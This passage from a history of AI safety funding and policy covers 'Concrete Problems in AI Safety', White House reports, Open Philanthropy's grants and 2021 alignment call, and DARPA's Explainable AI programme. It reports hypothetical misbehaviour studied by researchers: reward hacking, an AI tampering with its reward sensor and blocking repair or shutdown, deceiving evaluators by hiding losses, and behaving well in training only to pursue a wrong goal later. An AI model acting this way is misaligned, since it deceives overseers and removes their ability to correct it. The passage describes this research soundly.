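| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the job | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Must decide whether a stray phone is rubbish without asking everyone |
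| Safe exploration | Trial and error includes dangerous trials | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor |

Side effects show why such problems are hard to fix. A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything it might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. The robot would lose points in proportion to d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the room's current state, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. If a person moved a chair, the distance would grow, and the robot would lose fewer points by putting the chair back.

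A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. The person would have moved the chair in either case, so the robot is not penalised for it. However, standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer measures the difference between the two versions of the room, because a spinning fan can count either as unchanging or as changing all the time.

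"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discussed penalising a robot's potential influence, so that it would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to spill any. An existing measure called empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could pass to the future state of its surroundings. It measures how precisely the agent can control its surroundings rather than how much it can affect them. A robot that can only press or not press a button has at most one bit of empowerment, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. If someone wrote down the robot's every move, its empowerment would rise to the maximum, although the world would barely change.

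"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" solved none of its five problems, but suggested experiments that machine-learning researchers could start immediately. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent agents, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected the same problems to matter more as systems became more capable. People who disagreed about Bostrom's argument could therefore work on the same problems. The paper supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but treated accidents as a separate class of problem.

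### Responses to the White House

Both groups used the new vocabulary when OSTP asked for written comments that summer. OSTP received 161 responses, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints passages from some of those that discussed safety or long-term risk. Bostrom recommended immediate research on scalable oversight, reward hacking, interruptibility and learning people's values. The first two have the same names as problems in the paper. Alex Kozak of X, Google's research laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed all five of the paper's problems as the right ones for companies building real products.

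Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wanted public funding for a discipline of AI safety engineering. He wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. He could rely on established safety engineering because he expected advanced systems to fail in familiar ways. Andrew Critch of MIRI disagreed about loss of control. He expected a very capable system to find clever ways around its constraints, as human attackers do, so its designers would need a theory of its behaviour before they tested it.

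### The October report

On 12 October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates research policy across agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report reproduces the whole list of cleaning-robot examples and presents them as instances of the larger difficulty of moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an open one where unpredictable things happen. The Council thought AI was still partly a craft, and recommended that AI and safety professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering, as Smith had proposed.

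The Council also connected safety with fairness, which Amodei and colleagues had treated separately. It argued that in both, engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that failures are unlikely. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a program trained to detect false names learns that unique first names are more likely to be invented. The rule works across the population, but it wrongly flags members of a small ethnic group whose names are rare only because the group is small. As with the vase, the designers did not intend the harm, and the rule does well on the measure they chose.

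The Council accepted the view, which it attributed to private-sector experts, that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away, and it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not these concerns were justified: deal with present risks to safety, security and privacy, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI nevertheless called the result very promising because it included that investment. The Council's reasoning depends on near-term methods continuing to work on much more capable systems, which Critch doubted.

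### The research plan and its 2019 update

The Council released a companion document on how to direct federal research money, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, more than 150 times the Institute's whole three-year round. Even a small shift in federal priorities towards AI safety could therefore have exceeded all philanthropic spending on it.

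The people who wrote the plan knew both NSF's letter and the Institute's work. Lynne Parker, who headed the NSF division responsible for the letter, led the task force with IARPA's director, Jason Matheny. Launchbury was a member, and the Council thanked Munoz-Avila for his help. The plan's section on verification repeats NSF's idea that systems may need to assess, diagnose and repair themselves.

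Two of the plan's seven strategies deal with safety and ethics. Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, quotes the research priorities released with the Institute's open letter, on the need to define good behaviour for each application. The Council wanted research on designing fairness and transparency into systems, and described several ways to build in ethical limits. One was to have a separate program check every action. A bank, for example, could use one program to decide on loans and another to block illegal decisions.

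Strategy 4, on safety and security, cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the priorities paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. It covers explainability, trust, verification and validation, and protection against attacks, which would have been familiar topics to a defence agency. A paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" covers systems that might rewrite their own software. The Council recommended research on how to check that such a system still follows its designers' original goals, confine it during evaluation, and infer what its users value. It also wanted values that provably survive self-modification, which was much closer to MIRI's mathematics than to anything in NSF's letter. The plan gave agencies a reason to fund this work, even though the companion report had stated that superintelligence should have little effect on policy.

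The Trump administration updated the plan in June 2019, after a February executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. According to MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs*, the reviewers kept all seven strategies and added an eighth on partnerships between government and the private sector. The headings on ethics and safety did not change, according to the list published by the Computing Community Consortium (2019), which represents computing researchers. But the headings did not commit any agency to spend money. In his letter introducing the White House's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), Michael Kratsios, the president's deputy assistant for technology policy, wrote that it set expectations for the government's overall portfolio and did not define specific research agendas for agencies.

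## Open Philanthropy's AI grants, 2015 to 2022

The federal research plan encouraged agencies to fund long-term AI safety but gave them no money for it. Open Philanthropy could spend its funds as its senior staff judged best, and by March 2019 it had given more than $110 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. It began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a project of GiveWell, and dates its independence to 2017. Most of its funds came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

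### The case for the cause

In 2015 Open Philanthropy published a brief first study of AI risk to help it decide whether to go further. It cited a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The foundation considered deliberate misuse as well as the loss of control that worried Bostrom. Governments could use machine learning to analyse data from mass surveillance, and an AI system that helped run a country's military could upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to the foundation, thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI.

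The foundation counted the Future of Life Institute's open letter as a reason for concern, whatever its signatories had meant by it. If they thought loss of control deserved research, their expertise supported the cause. If they had signed without much thought, the people best placed to examine the risk were not examining it, which was also a reason to prepare. This reasoning leaves little room for expert opinion to count against the cause. The foundation did look for careful arguments that preparation was unnecessary, but found most of them unconvincing. Many critics discussed machines driven by hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom and Russell worried about machines that faithfully pursue a badly chosen goal.

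The foundation took more seriously the objection that early grants might add little if the largest risks were decades away, because other people might do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand. It replied that some risks might arrive sooner and that a research field can take years to mature.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation, set out the full case for making AI a major priority in an essay that Open Philanthropy published in May 2016. He judged causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (whether useful work is possible).

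His argument about importance rested on "transformative AI", which he defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, or by 2036. He was moderately confident in that figure and highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. Even after discounting the stakes tenfold for the possibility that the work would not matter in that period, he thought they exceeded those of any issue the foundation had taken on in American domestic policy.

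Karnofsky wrote that these risks did not apply to the AI systems of 2016. A fault in TaxiNet might wreck an aircraft, which would give an aviation agency good reason to study it, but the foundation's interest would depend on whether the same kind of fault in a far more capable system could cause a global catastrophe. Karnofsky gave lower priority to job losses from automation, because they would probably happen gradually, they would do less extreme damage and they already received more attention.

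Karnofsky used reinforcement learning to illustrate one possible catastrophe. DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari games by rewarding it with the game score. A much more capable system with access to the outside world might discover that it could earn the maximum reward by altering the sensor that reports the score, and then preventing anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. It might not find this strategy until it was sophisticated and had plenty of real-world data, so it could pass every test and fail only in use. Karnofsky did not think a global accident was likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions.

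Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because he believed transformative AI would use such different methods that technical work done in advance would be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because AI that arrived within 20 years would be more likely to use methods like existing ones, and partly because researchers had shown him specific problems to work on. He also argued that grants could succeed by increasing the number of technically trained people who think about the risks, even if the research itself proved useless. This is a plausible account of how fields grow, but it makes failure harder to detect, because a grant with no useful results can still count as field-building.

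### How neglectedness steered the money

The neglectedness criterion assumes diminishing returns. If every doubling of spending on a problem yields about the same amount of progress, an extra $1 million doubles the spending in a field that has only $1 million, but adds less than a 700th of a doubling to the federal agencies' $1.1 billion. A donor who reasons this way will avoid subjects that agencies already fund, even important ones.

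Whether a field counts as neglected depends heavily on where the donor draws its boundaries. In the 2015 report, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, another adviser, recommended research topics including systems that know when their predictions are unreliable, systems whose decisions people can understand, and systems that cope with changes in context. NSF asked for work on the first of these in its letter of August 2015, and DARPA was already planning a programme on the second. The government was thus involved in "reliable machine learning", but Karnofsky could reasonably call "reducing risks from transformative AI" neglected. Because the foundation believed an agency could fund the same topic without filling that gap, it looked for researchers who shared its purpose.

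Karnofsky knew some government funders were interested in the area, but he wrote that they "appear to operate under heavy constraints", which he did not specify. Elon Musk, the other large private donor, had turned his attention to OpenAI, the research company he had helped found in 2015. Karnofsky acknowledged some doubt about whether the area was neglected, since well-funded AI companies might eventually do all the useful work themselves.

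### The main grants

In 2016 Karnofsky expected to commit more staff time than money, because he saw few projects ready to fund. The grants soon became much larger.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
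| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over two years |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11,955,246 over five years |

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's work, which fell outside the usual academic subfields. The foundation says it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review them. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research plans, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

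Four of the five results concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, nobody can calculate a digit of pi far enough out, but a sensible reasoner would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory doesn't explain this, because the digit is fixed by logic and an ideal reasoner would know it. MIRI thought designers would need a theory of such reasoning to understand highly capable agents. The fifth result was about programs that reason reliably about programs like themselves.

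Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In the foundation's summary, its advisers judged all five results to be roughly what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which was close to the scenario Karnofsky had given as his reason for urgency. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. The foundation saw no better way to assess the work, so neither side could do much to test this prediction.

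The foundation had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It settled on $500,000, with a strong chance of renewal, "despite our strong reservations". It was unsure of its own judgement, and noted that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI. It wanted to reward MIRI for describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, and expected MIRI's work to attract less money from traditional sources than other research would. But it worried that MIRI's blunt manner had made mainstream researchers reluctant to work on the subject. MIRI (2016) called the award its largest grant to date.

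A year later the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million, enough to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)*, published on 16 October 2017, attributes much of the change to one very positive review of MIRI's theory of logical uncertainty, by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in safety. Most advisers remained sceptical. Open Philanthropy explained that the review had strengthened the case that MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable, and that a large grant would look less like a special endorsement now that it had made others. An NSF review panel would probably have rejected a proposal that most of its members doubted, but Open Philanthropy cared more about the best plausible outcome than the average opinion.

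The grant for a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, was a more conventional attempt to build a field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced it on 29 August. According to Open Philanthropy, a well-funded centre at a major university would give students somewhere to learn about safety, let existing researchers spend more time on it, and make the subject part of mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff were studying how philanthropists had built earlier fields and thought that new academic centres were very common in the successful cases. The planned research included learning people's values from text and video, and handling goals that contain imprecise words such as "health".

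Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7 million to $10 million. The foundation decided not to wait for NSF's answer, which was months away and uncertain. With its decision, it recorded a forecast of a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation among the foundation's advisers. The foundation's 2021 renewal more than doubled the annual sum, from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the second figure and records a change to the amount in April 2024.

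Karnofsky's 2016 essay had also proposed "pipeline building", including fellowships for people who would know both machine learning and its potential risks. From 2018 the foundation ran a fellowship for doctoral students in AI. American doctoral students in computer science often depend on a supervisor's research grant and work on the topic it funds, which in many laboratories is a federal agency's. A fellowship lets them choose a topic that no agency has asked for. The fellowship also avoided a weakness of the 2015 round, in which the typical grant would not have covered one student.

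**OpenAI.** In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million in general support to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Most of OpenAI's work only made AI more capable, as Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged. The Future of Life Institute had refused to fund such work in 2015. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and the foundation replied with a larger proposal that gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit roughly once a week.

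The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on safety if transformative AI arrived early. It also hoped that OpenAI would give safety researchers a place to work alongside leading AI researchers and make their subject more respectable. The main argument against the grant is that it helped speed up the technology whose risks concerned the foundation. The foundation was right about OpenAI's importance, since the company became a leading AI developer. It is much harder to establish whether the board seat, which Karnofsky held for a few years, made OpenAI safer, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without him.

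The largest grant, $55 million, created the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which advises American policymakers on AI and other technologies. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, formerly of IARPA. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior research analyst at the foundation, told Inside Philanthropy that officials in Washington had shown a lot of demand for advice on AI policy. The grants to CSET and OpenAI made up roughly three-quarters of what the foundation had spent on AI by March 2019. Technical alignment research received much less, even counting the part of OpenAI's grant that supported it.

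Policy grants posed a problem the foundation called "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would help or harm. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce accidents, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a numerical example. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units. The foundation could accept many grants that achieved nothing, but was more reluctant to make grants that might do harm.

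It therefore favoured research, training and advice over campaigns for particular laws. By the end of 2020 it listed 37 grants that at least partly supported work on AI governance, 17 of them from that year. Some funded work on how to gain "high assurance" in advanced AI systems, by the researcher Andrew Lohn and by a team including Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official. DARPA had been funding work on this problem for years, but the foundation hoped the results would also apply to transformative AI.

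### Advisers, friends and disclosures

Open Philanthropy usually found its grantees through people its staff already knew. Karnofsky justified this in 2016 by arguing that badly chosen grants could do harm, for example by encouraging alarmist news coverage or backing research that leading scientists considered foolish. He thought a funder could best avoid such mistakes by staying in close touch with people who understood the subject, and he mentioned Dewey's past work with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI as an advantage.

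The four advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other people. To reduce one conflict of interest, the foundation asked MIRI for recent results, since Christiano might have collaborated on older ones. It also published anonymous versions of most of the reviews of MIRI's finished papers.

The OpenAI grant, then by far the foundation's largest in AI, involved closer ties. The foundation disclosed in its public write-up that Amodei and Christiano were OpenAI researchers as well as its technical advisers, that they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who headed the foundation, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In August 2017 the foundation generally stopped including such disclosures in its grant write-ups and removed most of the earlier ones, though it continued to record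 relationships internally.

Critics within the effective altruism movement argued that Open Philanthropy's approach to conflicts of interest was too weak. They pointed out that some foundations require employees with a conflict to withdraw from a decision, while Open Philanthropy took the conflict into account and let the employee stay involved. They also noted that the Amodeis later helped to found Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested. One critic thought that the foundation should avoid even the appearance of impropriety, because outsiders cannot judge each case. After 2017 the public had less information for judging later decisions, though none of this shows that the OpenAI grant was a bad one.

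Karnofsky himself saw a risk of an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism movement would keep confirming one another's views. To test this, he asked 35 AI researchers he did not know well for private conversations, and tried particularly hard to reach sceptics. He had spoken to 25 by the time he wrote the essay, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers in companies. Most of the 25 seemed generally supportive, though few had thought much about the subject. A few prominent researchers he suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably leaned towards agreement. Open Philanthropy also says in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagree.

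Open Philanthropy's staff did disagree, for example about MIRI, but mostly among people who already accepted that the problem was important. It was still making grants within this circle in 2022, when it gave $175,000 to Dewey, a former staff member, for a website on AI risk and proposals for safety experiments.

### The call of 2021

Open Philanthropy issued its own open call on 28 October 2021 (abergal 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*). Asya Bergal, whose username is abergal, wrote the introduction with Nick Beckstead, the program officer who had led the review of MIRI. Anyone could apply, including people with no university post. An early draft offered up to $750,000 per project, and the final version raised this to $1 million over two years. Per year, that maximum was about eight times what the average project in the 2015 round had received.

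In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, Bergal and Beckstead defined alignment as the problem of creating systems that are more capable than their designers and robustly try to do what the designers intended. They limited the call to deep learning, which the 2015 round had largely left out. They considered it plausible that AI would do most productive work more cheaply than people by the end of the century, and worried that such systems might seek power to pursue unintended goals.

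The obvious way to prevent this is to have people score a system's behaviour and train it on the scores. For example, a company could train an AI system to manage its finances by having managers rate its decisions. Bergal and Beckstead listed four ways this approach could fail.

- *Inadequate feedback*: the managers cannot follow a complicated transaction well enough to rate it correctly.
- *Deceiving evaluators*: the system learns that hiding a loss earns a higher rating than reporting it.
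- *Competent misgeneralisation*: all the training took place while the economy was growing, and the system learned to expand at any cost. In a recession it continues to expand, with great skill, until the company fails.
- *Deceptive misgeneralisation*: the system has the wrong goal and knows that the managers would correct it, so it behaves perfectly during training and pursues the goal after the company puts it in charge.

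The last is the hardest to find by testing, because such a system would produce good test results. Bostrom had described the same possibility in *Superintelligence*. In 2021 all this was mostly a forecast about future systems, though researchers had already documented simple cases of systems exploiting badly chosen rewards.

The foundation invited proposals in four directions, each with its own longer description.

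**Measuring and forecasting risks.** Steinhardt helped write this part, which sought ways to measure dangers such as reward hacking and predict how they would change as systems improved. For example, a team might train a series of increasingly large models to maximise an imperfect score, then have careful judges rate the results. If the score kept rising while the ratings fell, larger models would be exploiting the score more effectively, and the researchers could estimate how quickly the problem was growing. The foundation was particularly interested in risks that might appear suddenly, which a record of gradual progress would not reveal.

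**Enhancing human feedback.** In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, gave the example of a model trained to increase quarterly profits. She suggested that its easiest strategies might include theft, manipulating accountants, and gaining influence over regulators. Human ratings would be better than a simple measure like profit, but only if people could judge the work. Cotra was especially interested in methods that let people without specialist knowledge reliably rate legal advice, medical advice or computer code. She favoured experiments on GPT-3, then one of the largest language models.

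One such experiment is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *AI alignment prize suggestion* describes a version in which the model writes short computer programs. Expert software engineers first train it with demonstrations and ratings. The researchers then try to reach the same performance with people who cannot program. These people might break each task into small steps or get help from another AI system.

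Suppose that the model solves 80% of test puzzles after training by experts and 40% after ordinary training by novices. If novices using a new method bring it to 70%, the method has closed (70 − 40)/(80 − 40), or three-quarters, of the gap. Researchers can check whether the method works by comparing its result with the experts', which they could not do for a system already better than every human. The experiment is limited because a method that lets novices match experts may not let experts supervise a system far more capable than they are.

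The foundation wanted interpretability researchers to work out how neural networks compute their answers. Projects could translate small groups of artificial neurons into algorithms that people understand, look for larger structures, or study neurons that respond to several unrelated things. An engineer who labels a neuron a "cat detector" will misunderstand the network if that neuron also responds to cars. Bergal and Beckstead hoped that this research would reveal a system's undesirable goals before it met the conditions that brought them out. The explanations were meant for the people who build and check a system, and might mean nothing to its ordinary users.

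**Truthful and honest AI.** Owain Evans, a grantee in both of the Future of Life Institute's rounds, helped write this part. A truthful system avoids saying false things, and an honest one accurately reports what it believes. A system that wrongly believes a bridge is open, and tells a driver so, is honest but not truthful. If it believes the bridge is closed but says it is open, it is dishonest even if the bridge is open. Proposals could develop definitions, tests or training methods. The foundation also required good performance on standard benchmarks, since a system could avoid saying anything false by refusing to answer every question. The foundation hoped honest systems would also help with the problem of feedback, by telling evaluators what a proposed action would really do.

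Karnofsky included formal verification of deep learning among the relevant problems in 2016, but it was not one of the four directions in 2021. DARPA would have been a more obvious source of funding for an expert in proving software correct.

Applicants wrote proposals of two to five pages and had to explain how success would help to avoid the failures on the foundation's list or otherwise reduce the chance that power-seeking AI would deprive humanity of its influence over the future. The foundation said it would examine that explanation critically. This requirement addressed the relabelling that had worried the foundation after the 2015 round. It also meant that someone who cared about unreliable medical software, but doubted that AI would ever seek power, would have to argue from a premise they didn't hold. NSF's broader impacts test, by contrast, let applicants describe the benefits in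 their own terms.

The foundation closed applications on 17 January 2022, after a week's extension, and made the awards in April. Three versions of its published record give different totals. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists $14,459,002, a copy from Open Philanthropy lists $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' version of the same title lists $16,604,737. The foundation probably added grants after the first announcement, because the version with the highest total includes Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, who is missing from the interpretability winners in the $15.7 million version. The lowest total is about twice what the Future of Life Institute planned to spend in 2015.

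The winners included established academics from outside the circle around the foundation's advisers, such as Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who worked on interpretability, and Samuel Bowman at New York University, who worked on human feedback. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who won a grant for measuring risks, already collaborated with the Berkeley centre. The foundation returned to open calls after 2022, with NSF in 2023 and on its own in 2025, when Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* gave expected spending of roughly $40 million over five months.

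### Other donors

Individuals and smaller funds, many of them connected with effective altruism, supported some of the same organisations. Jaan Tallinn remained an important donor, and Blake Borgeson gave MIRI $300,000 shortly before its first Open Philanthropy grant. The largest newcomer was the FTX Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, financed from early 2022. Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to lead it, so the fund mainly added money rather than independent judgement about whom to support. The sandwiching proposal was an entry in the fund's public competition for ideas. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees lost money they had been promised. That month Open Philanthropy gave $5,160,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does technical research and field-building, according to Open Philanthropy's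 *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*.

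## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in August 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 to 2021. XAI sought explanations for people who use AI systems and have to decide whether to believe them, while Open Philanthropy's call later in 2021 sought explanations of neural networks for the people who build and check them. David Gunning, XAI's programme manager, had previously managed the DARPA project that produced Siri.

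### The analyst and the test operator

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describes two people who need a machine to explain its behaviour. One is an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items from huge collections of video, pictures and text. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software may get worse as new data diverge from its training data. The analyst has to decide which items deserve more time and which to report as evidence. The other is an operator who tests a new autonomous system, such as a drone, and decides which missions it can handle. Conditions on a mission often differ from those the designers planned for, so good results in earlier tests don't guarantee success. An operator who knew that a taxiing system relied on painted markings, for example, could keep it away from runway crossings.

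DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Early AI programs reasoned by logic about symbols that people could more or less read, so a list of their steps gave a basis for an explanation, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real-world conditions. Machine learning worked much better, but it builds its own internal representations, which mean little to people. DARPA saw an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable method and decision trees closer to the opposite. It wanted a range of techniques that would make systems easier to explain without giving up much accuracy. The tension was a working assumption, and the graph DARPA used to illustrate it was not based on real data.

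The day after the announcement, Gunning (2016) briefed possible applicants in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* on the questions a user should be able to answer: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it. He marked the last one as "extra credit". DARPA thought most machine learning systems of the time couldn't let users correct their mistakes.

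DARPA asked applicants which user decisions their explanations would support, while Open Philanthropy later asked its applicants how their work would reduce the risk from power-seeking AI.

### The teams and the money

DARPA required every development team to pair a machine-learning group with a group that studied how people interact with computers. Gunning told applicants to expect 8 to 12 of these teams, each receiving about $800,000 to $2 million a year, plus one team to work on the psychology of explanation. Even one year's funding at the low end was about five times the average project's total grant in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round.

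DARPA chose 11 development teams, which *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes in detail. The analyst's problem became a research area called data analytics, in which systems learned to classify items. The operator's problem became a research area called autonomy, in which systems learned by trial and error to carry out simulated missions.

| Lead organisation | Approach | What the user receives | Area |
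|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Deep learning, with extra networks that explain | Written reasons and highlighted pictures | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal model built by experiment | A narrative of causes | Both |
| UCLA | Graphs of parts and alternatives | A dialogue about parts, causes and goals | Both |
| Oregon State | Ordinary programs with learned decisions | Pictures and text for test pilots | Autonomy |
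| PARC | Neural networks with a model of human thinking | An annotated map of a drone's flight | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | Explainable reinforcement learning | Descriptions of behaviour | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Deep learning | Written justifications with visual evidence | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Deep learning with labelled neurons | Statements, pictures, past cases and rejected answers | Data analytics |
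| UT Dallas | Probabilistic logic | Diagrams that the user can correct | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Heatmaps and clusters of topics | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | Selection of teaching examples | Examples like and unlike the new case | Data analytics |

Some of these researchers already had connections with philanthropic safety work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists Thomas Dietterich on the Oregon State team and Manuela Veloso on the Carnegie Mellon team, both of whom held grants from the Future of Life Institute. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, on the Berkeley team, had written the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper with Stuart Russell.

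The programme cost $17.4 million in fiscal 2018 and $18.8 million in fiscal 2019, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019), which also requested $26.1 million for fiscal 2020. The three figures total about $62 million, excluding the first months of work in 2017 and the last months in 2020 and 2021. Each year's figure is larger than Open Philanthropy's entire 2021 call.

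DARPA also supervised the work more closely than a foundation would. It used contracts and similar agreements rather than grants. Teams had to report on their progress and spending every month, while the Future of Life Institute's grantees reported once a year. They also had to expect a visit from DARPA at least once a year and hand over their source code.

### Deep explanation

DARPA suggested three strategies for making a system explainable and let applicants combine them or propose others. One of these, *deep explanation*, modifies or adds to a neural network so that it produces explanations.

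One way to explain a network's decisions is to train a second network to describe them. The first network identifies the bird in a photograph. The second, trained on descriptions written by people, uses the first network's internal features to produce a sentence. In Gunning's example, the sentence identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. DARPA saw it as an advantage that nobody has to work out what the first network's features mean. But because the second network was trained on what people say about woodpeckers, it might mention the red spot even if the first network had relied on the tree bark in the background.

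Raytheon BBN's team tried to find out what individual neurons respond to. The researchers run a network on pictures in which people have outlined objects and their parts, record where each neuron responds strongly, and label the neuron with the object or part that matches best. A common measure of the match is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron responds across 100 pixels and the wheels cover 120, with 60 in common, the score is 60/(100 + 120 − 60), or 0.375. When the network classifies an image as a bicycle, the system can then report that the neurons for wheels and handlebars contributed most.

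The team also used heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that mattered most to a decision. Grad-CAM, a method for making them, calculates how much the score for a label such as "bicycle" would rise if each internal feature became slightly stronger. It multiplies the map of where each feature appears by that amount, adds the maps together and keeps only the positive areas.

Oregon State's approach reduced how much of a program needed explaining. A programmer writes an ordinary program for, say, a strategy game, but leaves certain decisions open, such as whether to attack or defend. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make each of these decisions. Another network compresses each decision into a few features, and people name each feature after studying examples in which it is active. The user can read the ordinary code and needs explanations only for the learned decisions.

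### Interpretable models

An alternative is to learn a model that people can read directly. DARPA's examples included a method, previously used to predict strokes, that learns short lists of rules. An invented example of such a list is: if the patient has had a stroke before, the risk is 30%; otherwise, if the patient is over 75, it is 15%; otherwise it is 4%. An algorithm searches for a short list that fits the data well, and the first rule that applies explains the prediction.

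UCLA's team used "and-or graphs", which break a scene into parts and alternatives. "Loading a truck" might require a truck *and* a crate *and* something moving the crate, which could be a forklift *or* a person. The system explains its answers by showing which branches it chose and how confident it was in each, and it can predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The team at UT Dallas used probabilistic models with a restricted structure that lets a computer answer questions about them efficiently. A user watching the system analyse a cooking video could inspect the model, correct it or add background knowledge.

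When a model serves as its own explanation, the explanation cannot misdescribe it. DARPA accepted that such models might be less accurate. They may also be less transparent than they look. UCLA's graphs, for example, took their lowest-level features from neural networks, so a user could follow the reasoning from "crate" to "loading" and still not know why the system had identified a crate.

### Model induction

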